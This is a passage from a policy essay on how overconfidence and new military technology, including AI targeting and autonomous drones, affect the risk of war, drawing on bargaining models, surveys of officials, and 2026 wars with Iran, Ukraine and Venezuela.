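Fey and Ramsay's proof assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that either side can obtain a settlement instead. They make these assumptions deliberately, to separate optimism from other causes of war. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that the assumptions allow one state to impose peace on another that prefers to fight. Taiwan, for example, could avoid a war by surrendering, but it could not make Beijing accept a compromise that Beijing thought worse than an invasion.

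Slantchev and Tarar use a model in which one side makes an offer and the other either accepts it or fights. Suppose the challenger may have built decoys that fool the defender's drones, and only the challenger knows whether it has. With decoys, its chance of winning is 0.7, so it will accept no offer below 60. Without them, its chance is 0.3, so it will accept as little as 20.

If the defender offers 60, it is sure of peace and keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the challenger has no decoys, but must fight a war worth only 20 to it when the challenger does. The low offer has the higher expected payoff as long as the defender thinks the probability of decoys is below two-thirds. If the defender makes that offer and the challenger does have decoys, the two sides go to war even though neither has reasoned badly.

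Slantchev and Tarar call the defender optimistic whenever it makes the low offer, and by that definition war happens in their model only when both sides are optimistic. The definition is broad enough to include a defender that thinks decoys are 60 percent likely and puts its own chance of winning at only 0.46, because it still makes the low offer. Added to the challenger's 0.7, that gives 1.16, which is below the limit of 1.2. Both sides would have preferred a split giving the challenger 62 to a war, but the defender offered less in the hope that the challenger would accept. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, conclude that in models where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

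The two pairs of theorists therefore disagree partly about a definition. The decoy example fits Taiwan better than the dice game does, because China could start a war by itself. It also suggests that secrecy about new weapons is dangerous even when governments are completely realistic about their own chances.

### How well officials judge uncertainty

Officials may be overconfident in practice. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries. They were attending courses at four defense colleges and schools, and in most groups more than 90 percent took part. Each person estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, and some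 were forecasts that Friedman scored later.

When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each official by averaging the squared gaps between their estimates and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence canceled out its benefit.

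A little training improved participants' scores. Friedman randomly assigned some of them to spend about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Those who read this averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). That closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained officials and someone who always answers "50 percent". Because each person took only one survey, the experiment does not show whether the improvement lasted.

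Another part of the study comes close to measuring mutual optimism. For example, some participants estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average estimates should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110 percent on average, because people find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false. In the island example, two estimates that add up to 110 percent still leave room for a deal at the original cost of war, but not if each side expects war to cost it less than 5.

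The 110 percent figure cannot be applied to a real crisis, however. Friedman's participants were not judging their own armed forces, and psychologists find that people overrate themselves more than they overrate others. The participants also answered quickly. Governments can do better when they take their time. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. But leaders do not always use such work. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, senior Bush administration officials made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks.

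The political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested in 2006 whether overconfident people start wars, using an experimental wargame with about 200 players. The more overconfident players were more likely to make unprovoked attacks. The experiment did not assign confidence at random, so an aggressive temperament could explain both the players' overconfidence and their attacks. The players also risked none of the losses that make real leaders hesitate.

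History offers some evidence that overconfidence causes wars. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites estimates that states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and most of them since 1945. Losing does not prove that a government misjudged its chances. A challenger that holds 30 percent of a disputed island and has an even chance of winning all of it gains on average by attacking, yet it will lose half the time. A government unhappy enough with its position may even have good reason to start a war it will probably lose.

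### Why new weapons are easy to overrate

Officers can judge an old weapon by decades of use, including use by their enemies. When a weapon is new, each government knows its own test results in detail but little about its rival's countermeasures. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Herbert Lin argues that the American armed forces are especially prone to expecting too much too soon.

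His clearest example is the Navy's rail gun, which used electricity instead of explosives to fire projectiles at several times the speed of sound. It was expected to have a range of more than 200 nautical miles. Navy officials and contractors called it revolutionary, and it did well in early tests. But the heat wore out its barrel quickly, and it needed so much power that it fired slowly and strained a ship's power supply. The Navy canceled the program in 2021, after spending about $500 million over fifteen years.

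Lin attributes overconfidence in technology to individual psychology, military culture and the way the Pentagon distributes money. Planners concentrate on the best case and forget how long similar projects took. Many Americans credit radar and the atomic bomb with winning the Second World War, so they readily expect another invention to win the next war. Officers also learn a "can-do" attitude that serves them well in battle but makes it hard to admit that an engineering problem may have no affordable solution. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, said that a shield against Soviet missiles was "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions". The United States spent tens of billions of dollars on the program without deploying any defensive weapon.

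Some of the optimism is insincere. A program manager who admits a weapon's faults may lose its funding to a competing program, so managers tend to write hopeful reports. These reports can make senior officials sincerely overconfident if they have no other source of information. A president deciding whether to defend Taiwan would be several steps removed from the engineers who know how often the drones miss.

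Planners also forget that the enemy will respond. Lin calls this the fallacy of the last move and illustrates it with MIRV, which lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads to separate targets. American officials in the early 1970s expected the Soviet Union to take a generation to match it, but the Soviets soon put multiple warheads on their own missiles, which were larger and could carry more of them. Each country could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with only a fraction of its own, so both had more reason to strike first in a crisis.

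AI software can be as overconfident as the people who use it. Lin describes an experimental program that engineers trained to recognize surface-to-surface missiles from pictures of a single missile taken at an angle. When they showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, but it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. Another program was trained to detect people from the way they walk, and Marines got past it by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. Lin also describes successes, including software that helps satellites detect missile launches earlier, and he recommends judging military AI case by case.

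A weapon that enters service but works less well than its owners believe is more likely to cause a war than one that fails before entering service, as the rail gun did. Its owners could easily overrate it during the early period of excessive trust that Horowitz expects, and a rival could be in its own period of distrust at the same time.

Suppose the two sides on the island are evenly matched and the challenger holds 45. The defender then acquires drones that raise its true chance of winning to 0.6. War is now worth 30 to the challenger and 50 to the defender, so both are still better off keeping the 45 and 55 they hold. But the defender overestimates the drones and puts its chance at 0.75, so it expects 65 from a war and will leave the challenger no more than 35. The challenger thinks the drones are useless and still expects 40 from a war. Because the two governments disagree about the drones,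 no division satisfies both, and they go to war.

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors have often attacked because they expected a new technology to bring an easy victory. In 1914 Germany relied on its railways and industry to defeat France quickly. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 it expected precision weapons to make the war in Iraq easy. The list is selective, as it mostly leaves out wars that went as planned and wars that sober leaders declined to fight. In Iraq, the technology did most of what its supporters had promised. American forces defeated the Iraqi army within weeks, and the mistake was to think that this would settle who governed the country afterward.

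### Do Washington and Beijing both expect a quick victory?

In *The Real Thucydides Trap*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Joshua Rovner (2026) argues that the United States and China could make the same mistake about each other. He compares them to Athens and Sparta, which went to war in 431 BC. Athens had the best navy in Greece and Sparta the best army. Each knew the other's strength and planned to win without confronting it.

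Athens had money for only three years of fighting and hoped that coastal raids would set off a slave revolt in Sparta, but the slaves did not revolt. Sparta hoped to lure the Athenians out from behind their walls and to borrow a navy from Persia, but the Athenians stayed inside and the Persians were not interested. Neither side could defeat the other's main forces, and neither had been hurt badly enough to give in. The war lasted 27 years and left Sparta, the winner, too weak to hold its position for long.

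Today China is the strongest land power in East Asia and the United States is the strongest at sea. Rovner thinks both expect technology to spare them a long war. China would use cyberattacks and antisatellite weapons to cut American forces off from one another, then fire missiles at their bases. The United States would begin by destroying Chinese command posts and communications. In both plans AI finds targets and helps commanders decide faster. If these opening attacks failed, China would still be secure on land and the United States would still have much of its navy, so neither would have to surrender.

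In terms of the island example, Rovner describes two governments that underestimate *a* and *b*, the losses from fighting. He is right to worry about this, because an accurate idea of those losses could prevent a war even if both sides were too confident of winning it. His evidence about what each government believes is weaker. For the Chinese side, he relies partly on a study by RAND, an American research organization, and its findings are more mixed than his essay suggests.

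*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reviews more than 100 articles that Chinese military journals and news outlets published between January 2024 and July 2025. Many of the writers expect AI to speed up the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Major General Zeng Haiqing writes of "instant kills" and of cheap drones that coordinate among themselves to overwhelm an enemy's defenses.

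But these are mainly hopes for faster attacks, which don't necessarily make a war shorter. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions or make drones cooperate, and no evidence that Chinese units had done either. They also report that Chinese military analysts do not treat AI as a "silver bullet". Two of them expect it to "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it, since an enemy could feed the software fake signals, maps and videos. Others say they lack realistic training data, and warn that AI may invent facts and that officers may overlook whatever it fails to show them.

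The PLA has also long doubted the abilities of its people. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own operational decisions, deploy their forces or cope with surprises. War at the speed Zeng imagines would test those skills. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues found in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (2026) that the PLA itself expects future wars to put growing demands on human decision-makers.

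Some Chinese writers are preparing for a war that continues after the opening attack. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes proposals to combine advanced air defenses with cheaper sensors and interceptors to withstand prolonged attacks. Chinese analysts also want networks that can reroute information when an enemy destroys part of the system. War on the Rocks' *Total War on Taipei* (2026) argues that "national total war", which includes attacks on Taiwan's will to fight, is central to Chinese planning for a possible war with the United States. An army that prepares for total war may still hope to win quickly, but it is not relying on its opening attack to decide the war.

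Published articles are imperfect evidence of what Chinese leaders think, and Wang and colleagues could read only summaries of some of the articles. Engineers who want funding have reason to make big promises, as American program managers do, and officers who want more training have reason to dwell on weaknesses. The articles do not show which view reaches Xi. If he came to believe that software could make up for the five incapables, one of the best reasons for Chinese caution would disappear.

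The evidence of American overconfidence is also mixed. Rovner cites military doctrine since the 1991 Gulf War and officials' celebration of recent operations in Venezuela and Iran, neither of which is a great power. President Trump boasted of the "Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems" that had helped to locate Iran's supreme leader. Yet many American analysts are pessimistic about a war with China. Scharre sees no American advantage in drones or AI, and others think the country is short of missiles. A plan for a quick victory also does not prove that the planners think one is likely, since they may plan to strike hard at the start because they expect to do badly in a long war.

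Each military wants to be faster than the other. CNA finds that Chinese writers measure their kill chain against the American one and imply that China must complete its own sooner. Hegseth's AI strategy is based on the idea that "speed wins". They cannot both be faster, and neither can find out which of them is without a war. Mutual optimism could grow from this kind of disagreement, though the published evidence does not show that it has yet.

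Shi Haiming, a professor at China's National University of Defense Technology, and two colleagues argue that autonomous weapons will remove some of the restraints on a "hegemonic country", plainly the United States, and make it readier to intervene abroad. Their warning suits Chinese diplomacy, but it follows from the same reasoning that makes drones attractive as a deterrent. If machines make an American promise to defend Taiwan more believable by reducing the losses the United States would suffer in keeping it, they also reduce the losses it would suffer in wars it would be wiser to avoid.

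### Impressing a rival without deterring it

Rovner advises American officials to say less in public about their technology. One reason is that they may come to believe their own publicity and forget that methods that worked against weak enemies may fail against strong ones. The advice holds even though boasting might seem to remedy mutual optimism, since a challenger that was sure the defender's drones worked would lower its estimate of its own chances and ask for less.

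His other reason is that China might be impressed by American forces and still not be deterred. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in a January 2026 raid, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described how satellites, cyber tools, drones and aircraft had worked together. Chinese officers could infer that the United States had learned to combine its forces well enough to defeat them on land, where they had felt safe. They might then decide that their only hope in a war was to shoot first.

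Demonstrating a weapon may deter a rival or tempt it to shoot first, depending largely on whether the weapon could survive a surprise attack. Scattered drones could survive one, but an operation that depends on satellites and a few headquarters might not. The more impressive such an operation looks, the more an enemy would gain by destroying the satellites and headquarters before it could begin. This is another reason to advertise the number and dispersal of the drones rather than the sophistication of the networks behind them.

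Rovner would also encourage routine meetings between lower-ranking American and Chinese officers, who could discuss how often complicated operations go wrong. He sees a use for covert sabotage too, and for cyberattacks that the victim is meant to discover. A military that cannot trust its own communications may doubt that it can carry out an elaborate plan for a quick victory. But a government that finds an enemy inside its command network may instead think that an attack is coming and strike first.

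### Why overconfidence survives

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman used a computer simulation to test whether needless defeats would eliminate overconfident states over time. They divided a map of 900 provinces among 50 states and gave each state a fixed confidence factor. A state with a factor of 2 believes it is twice as strong as it is, but it judges its neighbors' strength correctly. In each round, every state picks the neighbor it is most likely to beat and attacks if it thinks its chance is better than even. Actual strength determines the odds, and the winner takes a province.

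In a simulation by Johnson and colleagues, overconfident states came to dominate the map, although extreme overconfidence gave no advantage. The researchers repeated the simulation with different map sizes, numbers of states and other settings. In every version in which fighting itself carried no penalty, the typical survivor overestimated its own strength, on average by a factor of about 1.6.

Some overconfident states come to dominate mainly through luck. Overconfident states fight more wars, and many of them are destroyed, but a few win several in a row and become too large to stop. Cautious states seldom expand, and their neighbors slowly wear them down. Overconfident states are also more likely to join in when others attack a weak country, which then has to divide its forces. Because so many overconfident states are destroyed, the survivors' success does not show that overconfidence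 helps the average overconfident state.

The simulated states cannot negotiate or form defensive alliances, and a defeated state usually loses only one province. When Johnson and colleagues increased the losses from fighting itself, the advantage of overconfidence shrank, and it disappeared once those losses were high enough. A war between the United States and China would bring very heavy losses, and both have nuclear weapons. The researchers argue that past competition may have left modern leaders with a habit of overconfidence that no longer helps them.

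Overconfidence may also help a side in bargaining. Suppose that both sides on the island put their chances of winning at 0.7 when the true odds are even, and that the defender then corrects its mistake. It now expects only 40 from a war, so it can accept the challenger's demand for 60. This makes peace possible, but on the worst terms for the defender that an accurate judge of the odds would accept. A government that trains its officials to be more modest about their chances may therefore prevent a war but have to accept a worse settlement, unless its rival does the same.

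### The danger of underrating a real lead

Skepticism about new technology can also go too far. Lin quotes the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In 1977, government auditors criticized plans for GPS because its future users had not formally shown that they needed it. In the 1991 Gulf War, a portable GPS receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Today nearly every American vehicle, ship and guided weapon relies on the system, and the armed forces worry that they depend on it too much.

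The effect of underrating a lead depends on which side does it. Suppose drones have raised the defender's true chance of winning to 0.6, so that a war would be worth 50 to it. If the defender distrusts its drones and puts its chance at 0.3, it expects only 20 from a war. It might then give up as much as 80 of the island to avoid one, though it had no need to give up more than 50. The mistake makes war less likely, but the defender can end up conceding most of what the challenger could have hoped to win by fighting.

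If the challenger underrates the drones, it may attack and realize its mistake only when its ships begin to sink. American officials who play down their technology to avoid overconfidence could encourage Beijing to make this mistake. They can reduce the risk by telling their own government frankly how often the drones fail, while letting China see enough of them at work to know they often succeed.

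## What technological superiority achieved in recent wars

Governments get their best evidence of how well new weapons work from war. In 2026 the United States used its newest technology against Venezuela and Iran, while Russia and Ukraine entered the fifth year of a war in which both had changed their weapons many times. Technology might have helped the stronger side deter or coerce its opponent before the fighting, win battles, or achieve its political aim in the war.

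### The war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran during negotiations over its nuclear program. The first strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many senior commanders. Within hours Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and began to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas. A ceasefire began on April 8. Talks failed within a week, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed on July 8 after Iran attacked merchant ships, and the United States reimposed the blockade within a week.

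American military superiority did not compel Iran to accept Washington's terms without a war. In January and February the United States assembled its largest force in the region since 2003, and Iran still refused. Deterrence may have worked better earlier, because Iran responded to Israeli and American attacks in 2024 and 2025 with limited strikes. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) interprets that restraint as a strategy of keeping stronger options in reserve while studying how its enemies' missile defenses worked, but fear of a larger war would explain it equally well.

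Whatever the reason for Iran's restraint, it ended when the attackers killed Khamenei and called on Iranians to take over their government. Iran's leaders then had little to gain by holding back, like the person in Schelling's example who expects to be shot either way.

Iran's years of threats to close the strait also failed to deter the United States from attacking. President Trump called the war a "little excursion" that would last "four to five weeks", according to The Week's *What has the U.S. achieved in six months of war?* The bombing lasted 38 days, close to his forecast, but the war lasted much longer. His forecast is the clearest recent case of a government with a large technological lead expecting a short war.

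### Thirteen thousand targets

US forces claimed to have struck more than 5,000 targets in the first ten days of Operation Epic Fury, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. By the ceasefire they claimed 13,000, an average of about 340 a day. Planners relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which recommends targets and drafts courses of action. According to DefenseScoop, the military reportedly also used Anthropic's Claude.

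Maven's main contribution is speed. In an earlier demonstration described by CSET, the Georgetown research center, a 20-person Army team used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that classified use of the system rose by 89 percent in a month during the Iran campaign. At its peak, the system processed about 20 billion tokens (small chunks of text) in a day, roughly as many as 80,000 heavy users of a paid chatbot might use.

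These figures measure how much military staffs used the software, not whether it helped them fight better. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war. On the first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. It is not publicly known whether Maven played any part.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, says that humans always make the final decision to shoot. That is a weak safeguard if the human and the software rely on the same outdated record. CSET found a related problem in its case studies of ammunition supply and air planning, where the main obstacle was obtaining the data, much of it in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

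Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) compares what American commanders said they had destroyed with what Iran probably kept.

| Iranian forces | What US commanders reported | What may have survived |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Over 80% of missile facilities "gone" | A third to over half of the missiles, and 20–50% of the launchers |
| Attack drones | About 800 storage sites and every Shahed factory hit | Up to half of the drones |
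| Navy | 90% of the regular fleet sunk | Half of the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats |
| Sea mines | Over 95% destroyed | More than 200 |
| Air defenses | About 80% of systems destroyed | About 20% of systems |

By the usual measures, the war with Iran was a lopsided victory for the United States, but Iran did not need most of its weapons to keep fighting. Thirteen American service members died in the first 40 days, and Iran's missile attacks fell by 90 percent within a week, according to CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* Yet Iran reportedly fired more than 2,000 drones at the United Arab Emirates alone, and local commanders could continue without orders from Tehran. Drones are also easy to scatter and hide, so the last tenth may be much harder to find than the first.

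### How Iran closed the strait

Iran could close the strait without defeating the US Navy, because it only had to make the passage too risky for merchant crews and their insurers. *The Short-War Illusion* (Curlee, 2026), an essay for the national security site Lawfare, describes how Iran did this with drones, antiship missiles, fast boats and mines laid from ordinary fishing boats.

An Iranian contact mine can cost as little as $1,500. In 1988 one of them crippled the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the repairs took 18 months and cost $96 million. Clearing mines is also slow. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies needed 51 days to sweep about 900 of them from Kuwaiti waters, even with Iraq's maps. In 2026 Iran supplied no maps and said that it could not find all the mines it had laid, so shipping companies had to worry even about waters that might have had no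 mines.

The Strait of Hormuz was still shut in late August, according to Fortune's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut* (2026). The US Navy has since got some traffic through. Cooper says more than 4,000 commercial ships have crossed safely under American protection in recent months, but more than 100 ships a day used the strait before the war, so that is less than six weeks of normal traffic.

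Fighting there then intensified. The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer* reports that Iran hit at least 15 ships under American protection between mid-November and early December. It also reports that the United States has lost 69 drones since February, about a quarter of the Reaper fleet, at more than $20 million each. These large aircraft are closer to the expensive weapons of earlier offsets than to the cheap drones planned for Taiwan. On December 7, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described peace talks as stalled and reported that both sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring.

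### Did the United States lose?

According to the subtitle of Curlee's essay, the United States "won every battle but lost the war". Her main evidence is the June memorandum, which lifted American sanctions, released Iran's frozen assets and committed Washington and its partners to help pay for Iran's reconstruction. It reopened the strait but let Iran charge tolls after 60 days. She thinks the United States settled because it had reached the limit of what it would sacrifice in a war of choice, whereas Iran was fighting for survival.

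Iran has also given up little on the issues that led to the war. Khamenei's son succeeded him within days, and Iran kept its highly enriched uranium. Chatham House finds that Tehran's position on enrichment, missiles and support for armed groups abroad is much the same as before, and that it now also refuses to negotiate away control of the strait.

The White House judges the war by four narrower goals, which an official listed to Axios in April: destroying Iran's missile capacity, annihilating its navy, eliminating the armed groups it supports, and keeping it from ever having a nuclear weapon. The official said the military was "meeting or surpassing all of its benchmarks", according to *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* (2026). Cooper later told Congress that Iran's air force, which had flown 30 to 100 flights a day, was now flying none, as The Daily Wire's *Six months into the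 Iran war who is winning* reports.

CSIS agrees that Iran is far weaker. It will need time and money to rebuild, and Israel can bomb it again because it lacks effective air defenses. Its attacks on the Gulf states may also push them closer to Washington. A July opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, *The US-Iran war of attrition is taking a growing toll*, argues that a long war favors the United States because Iran's economy is suffering while oil markets are calming. The blockade had turned back 163 ships by December 3, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

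Both halves of the subtitle go too far. The United States has not won the battle over the strait. The war is also still going on, and the memorandum that looked like an American defeat collapsed within weeks. But of the White House's four goals, only the destruction of the navy is close to complete. Iran has no nuclear weapon, but it had none before the war. American technology was very good at destroying things Iran's government could survive without, but much less useful for getting that government to agree to anything.

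CSIS also warns that the war's heavy use of Tomahawk missiles and Patriot interceptors has left Europe and Asia short of both. Beijing has seen what American forces can do, but it also knows that they now have fewer missiles for another war.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia expected a short war when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It had far more aircraft, missiles and warships than Ukraine. It tried to kill President Volodymyr Zelensky and sent troops to take Kyiv within days. The plan failed, and by early April Russian forces had left the area around the capital.

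Ukraine's forces did not deter Russia's invasion. American forces had better technology than Russia's, but they did not deter it either, because President Biden had already ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine. An outside power's technological lead cannot deter an attacker that expects that power to stay out of the war. Russia has since taken about a fifth of the country but has not forced Ukraine's government to surrender.

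The war in Ukraine is better evidence than Iran of how long a lead in one kind of weapon lasts, because both sides have been able to respond to each other. Some leads lasted only weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by GPS, hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had cut this to 6 percent.

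Jamming also made radio-controlled drones unreliable. In the spring of 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a thin glass fiber, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. Ukraine was using large numbers of its own about a year later. Both armies also use software that lets a drone finish its attack after losing the link. But the fiber limits a drone's range and can snag, and decoys can fool the software.

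Copying a whole weapon has usually taken longer. Russia first fired Iran's Shahed-136 drones at Ukraine in September 2022 and was building its own version the following year. Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with drone boats in October 2022, but Russia did not report sinking a Ukrainian ship with one until August 2025. Ukraine had few large ships to attack, so the delay is only limited evidence about Russian engineering.

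Leads in this war have lasted from six weeks to almost three years. They were shortest when the other side could respond by changing its signals or tactics, and longer when it needed new factories. A country that relies on one feature in its drones will probably lose that advantage during a long war. Some advantages also depend on outsiders, as Russia found when it lost access to Starlink, which the American company SpaceX runs.

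### The raid on Venezuela

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, after a months-long American naval build-up had failed to persuade him to leave. The raid succeeded within hours, and Maduro's deputies stayed in office and began cooperating with Washington. In December, Trump still described the raid as a war won "in one day".

The Venezuela raid was a much easier task than the attack on Iran. Venezuela had been in economic ruin for years, and *The Real Thucydides Trap* judges that its security forces were no match for the Americans. The raid also needed only to remove one man, not to disarm a state. Iran had prepared for the loss of its leaders and could hurt the world economy in return. Washington Examiner's *Iran stands victorious* (2026) observes that Venezuela's weakened leadership gave in under pressure, but Iran's did not. The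 raid came only eight weeks before the attack on Iran and may have made that attack look less risky than it was, but there is no public evidence of how much it influenced the decision.

### How weapons and skills spread

Iran's Shahed drone shows how quickly other countries can adopt a proven weapon. The United States displayed its copy, LUCAS, in July 2025, less than three years after Russia first fired Shaheds at Ukraine. By the time American forces used LUCAS against Iran, two great powers had adopted a design from a heavily sanctioned country.

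*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* finds that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. It predicts that smaller wars will speed up competition in military AI, because they show which systems work and spread those systems to other countries. Soldiers also learn skills in war that are hard to learn from a manual, such as how to fly a drone through jamming or use one as part of an infantry attack.

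Skill in flying drones can also spread to groups that are not states. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and reports in 2025 claimed that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. The attacks had begun rising well before those reports, so the training cannot explain most of the increase. According to the paper, human skill has spread so far, but knowledge of AI has not. A targeting system like Maven should spread more slowly than a Shahed drone because it depends on satellites, secret data and trained staff.

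### What Beijing may have learned about Taiwan

Chinese sources offer little direct evidence of what lessons China has drawn from these wars, and most of it is technical. Since the attack on Iran, Chinese military writers have called for cheaper interceptors and sturdier networks as ways to survive an American air campaign. These proposals do not show whether Chinese leaders now think an invasion of Taiwan would be easier or harder.

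Many of China's visible actions began too early to be a response to the war with Iran, though Russia's failure at Kyiv could have influenced some of them. The PLA has tripled the size of its replica of Taiwan's Presidential Office Building since 2020 and practices storming it. It has been testing its floating bridges since early 2025, and it rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan's main ports in December 2025.

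Most of what American analysts say about the lessons China has drawn is therefore inference. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, acknowledges this. She suggests a PLA planner might reasonably conclude that killing Taiwan's leaders might not end resistance, that cheap weapons can close a strait to a stronger navy, and that a war that outlasts its opening attack favors the side more willing to endure. She expects China to respond by planning to cut Taiwan's undersea cables, improving its ability to clear mines, and preparing a blockade as an alternative to a landing.

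The same events could also make China bolder. A planner might conclude that Americans fight well for a few weeks and then tire of the expense, so China could outlast them. Curlee thinks this would be a dangerous mistake, because Taiwan would be fighting for its survival and a war there could become global or nuclear. China's oil reserves would replace more than four months of seaborne imports, but about 80 percent of its imported oil comes through the Strait of Malacca, which an enemy could close as Iran closed Hormuz.

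Taiwan would also find it harder to endure than Iran has. It imports about 97 percent of its energy, stores only days' worth of liquefied natural gas, and has no land border for friendly countries to send supplies across. Its leaders are concentrated in one metropolitan area. Chinese missiles can strike American forces up to 2,000 nautical miles from China, whereas Iran could barely reach them outside its region.

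Hormuz is also an imperfect guide to the Taiwan Strait because a tanker owner will turn back if there is a small chance of hitting a mine, while an invasion fleet may accept heavy losses. Mines and drones would have to sink enough ships, or delay them long enough, to make the landing fail. Iran's success still supports the case for denial around Taiwan, but it doesn't support the case for a technological lead, because Iran closed the strait with worse technology than its opponents had.

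### What these wars cannot show

In all three wars, the side with the stronger forces attacked first, so none of them shows whether a lead keeps a rival from attacking. They are better evidence on whether a country with a lead can be tempted into war, and whether a weaker country's defenses may fail to deter an attack even when they later prove hard to defeat. Ukraine and Iran could both hurt their attackers far more than those attackers seem to have expected. If Moscow and Washington had known this, they might not have attacked.

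Evidence from wars also covers only the cases in which deterrence failed. Russia has not invaded any of the NATO countries that supply Ukraine, and American technology may be one reason. But those countries also belong to a nuclear-armed alliance, and no one can observe how much the technology would deter Russia without it.

The wars also do not isolate the effect of AI. American aircraft controlled the sky over Iran from the start and would have destroyed many targets even with older planning methods. Maven may have made the planning faster or reduced the staff it required, but no public evidence compares the campaign with one fought without it.

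No two nuclear-armed great powers have ever fought each other with autonomous weapons or AI targeting. Iran and Venezuela are not great powers and have no nuclear weapons. Ukraine has none either, though Russia does. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and attacked each other with drones and missiles in May 2025, but they stopped after four days and neither is a great power. A 38-day bombing campaign like the one against Iran would be far riskier against China, which could answer attacks on its command posts and missile launchers with nuclear weapons.

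## Autonomous forces in a crisis

Fear or overconfidence can lead a government to decide to start a war. Autonomous weapons add the danger that shooting could begin by mistake, without such a decision, and spread before anyone in charge can stop it. This danger is most serious between nuclear powers such as the United States and China.

### How one mistake could spread

Suppose Chinese warships are exercising near Taiwan and American sea drones are following them. One drone's steering fails and it drifts toward a ship. The ship's software classifies it as an attacker and sinks it. The other drones are programmed to defend the group, so they fire on the ship. The Chinese fleet's defense network classifies this as the start of a larger attack and fires on every American drone and ship in range. Sailors on both sides die before an admiral on either side understands the first report.

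Each government now has records that seem to prove that the other attacked first. The Americans know that their drone was harmless, and the Chinese know that it was heading for their ship. Each must also judge whether the other is about to attack. In the earlier example of two rivals who share something worth 1,000, a side attacks once it thinks the chance of this is more than one in three. A few minutes of unexplained shooting could easily raise a government's estimate above that level.

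Whether the mistake spreads depends on how strongly each side's weapons react. If each attack provokes *r* attacks in reply on average, one mistaken attack results in a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … attacks, or 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. The total is 2 attacks if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1.5, the total passes 100 by the tenth round and keeps growing.

Speed determines how much escalation happens before people can intervene. Ten successive responses take 50 minutes if each takes five minutes, but only 50 seconds if each takes five seconds. Fast weapons are therefore most dangerous when they are programmed to hit back hard. A drone programmed to retreat when fired on could react in a millisecond and still calm the situation.

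Keating's Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) repeats Scharre's comparison of a "flash war" to the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 9 percent within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. The slide ended after a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. A flash war would have no exchange to pause it, and its losses could not be reversed as the market's were.

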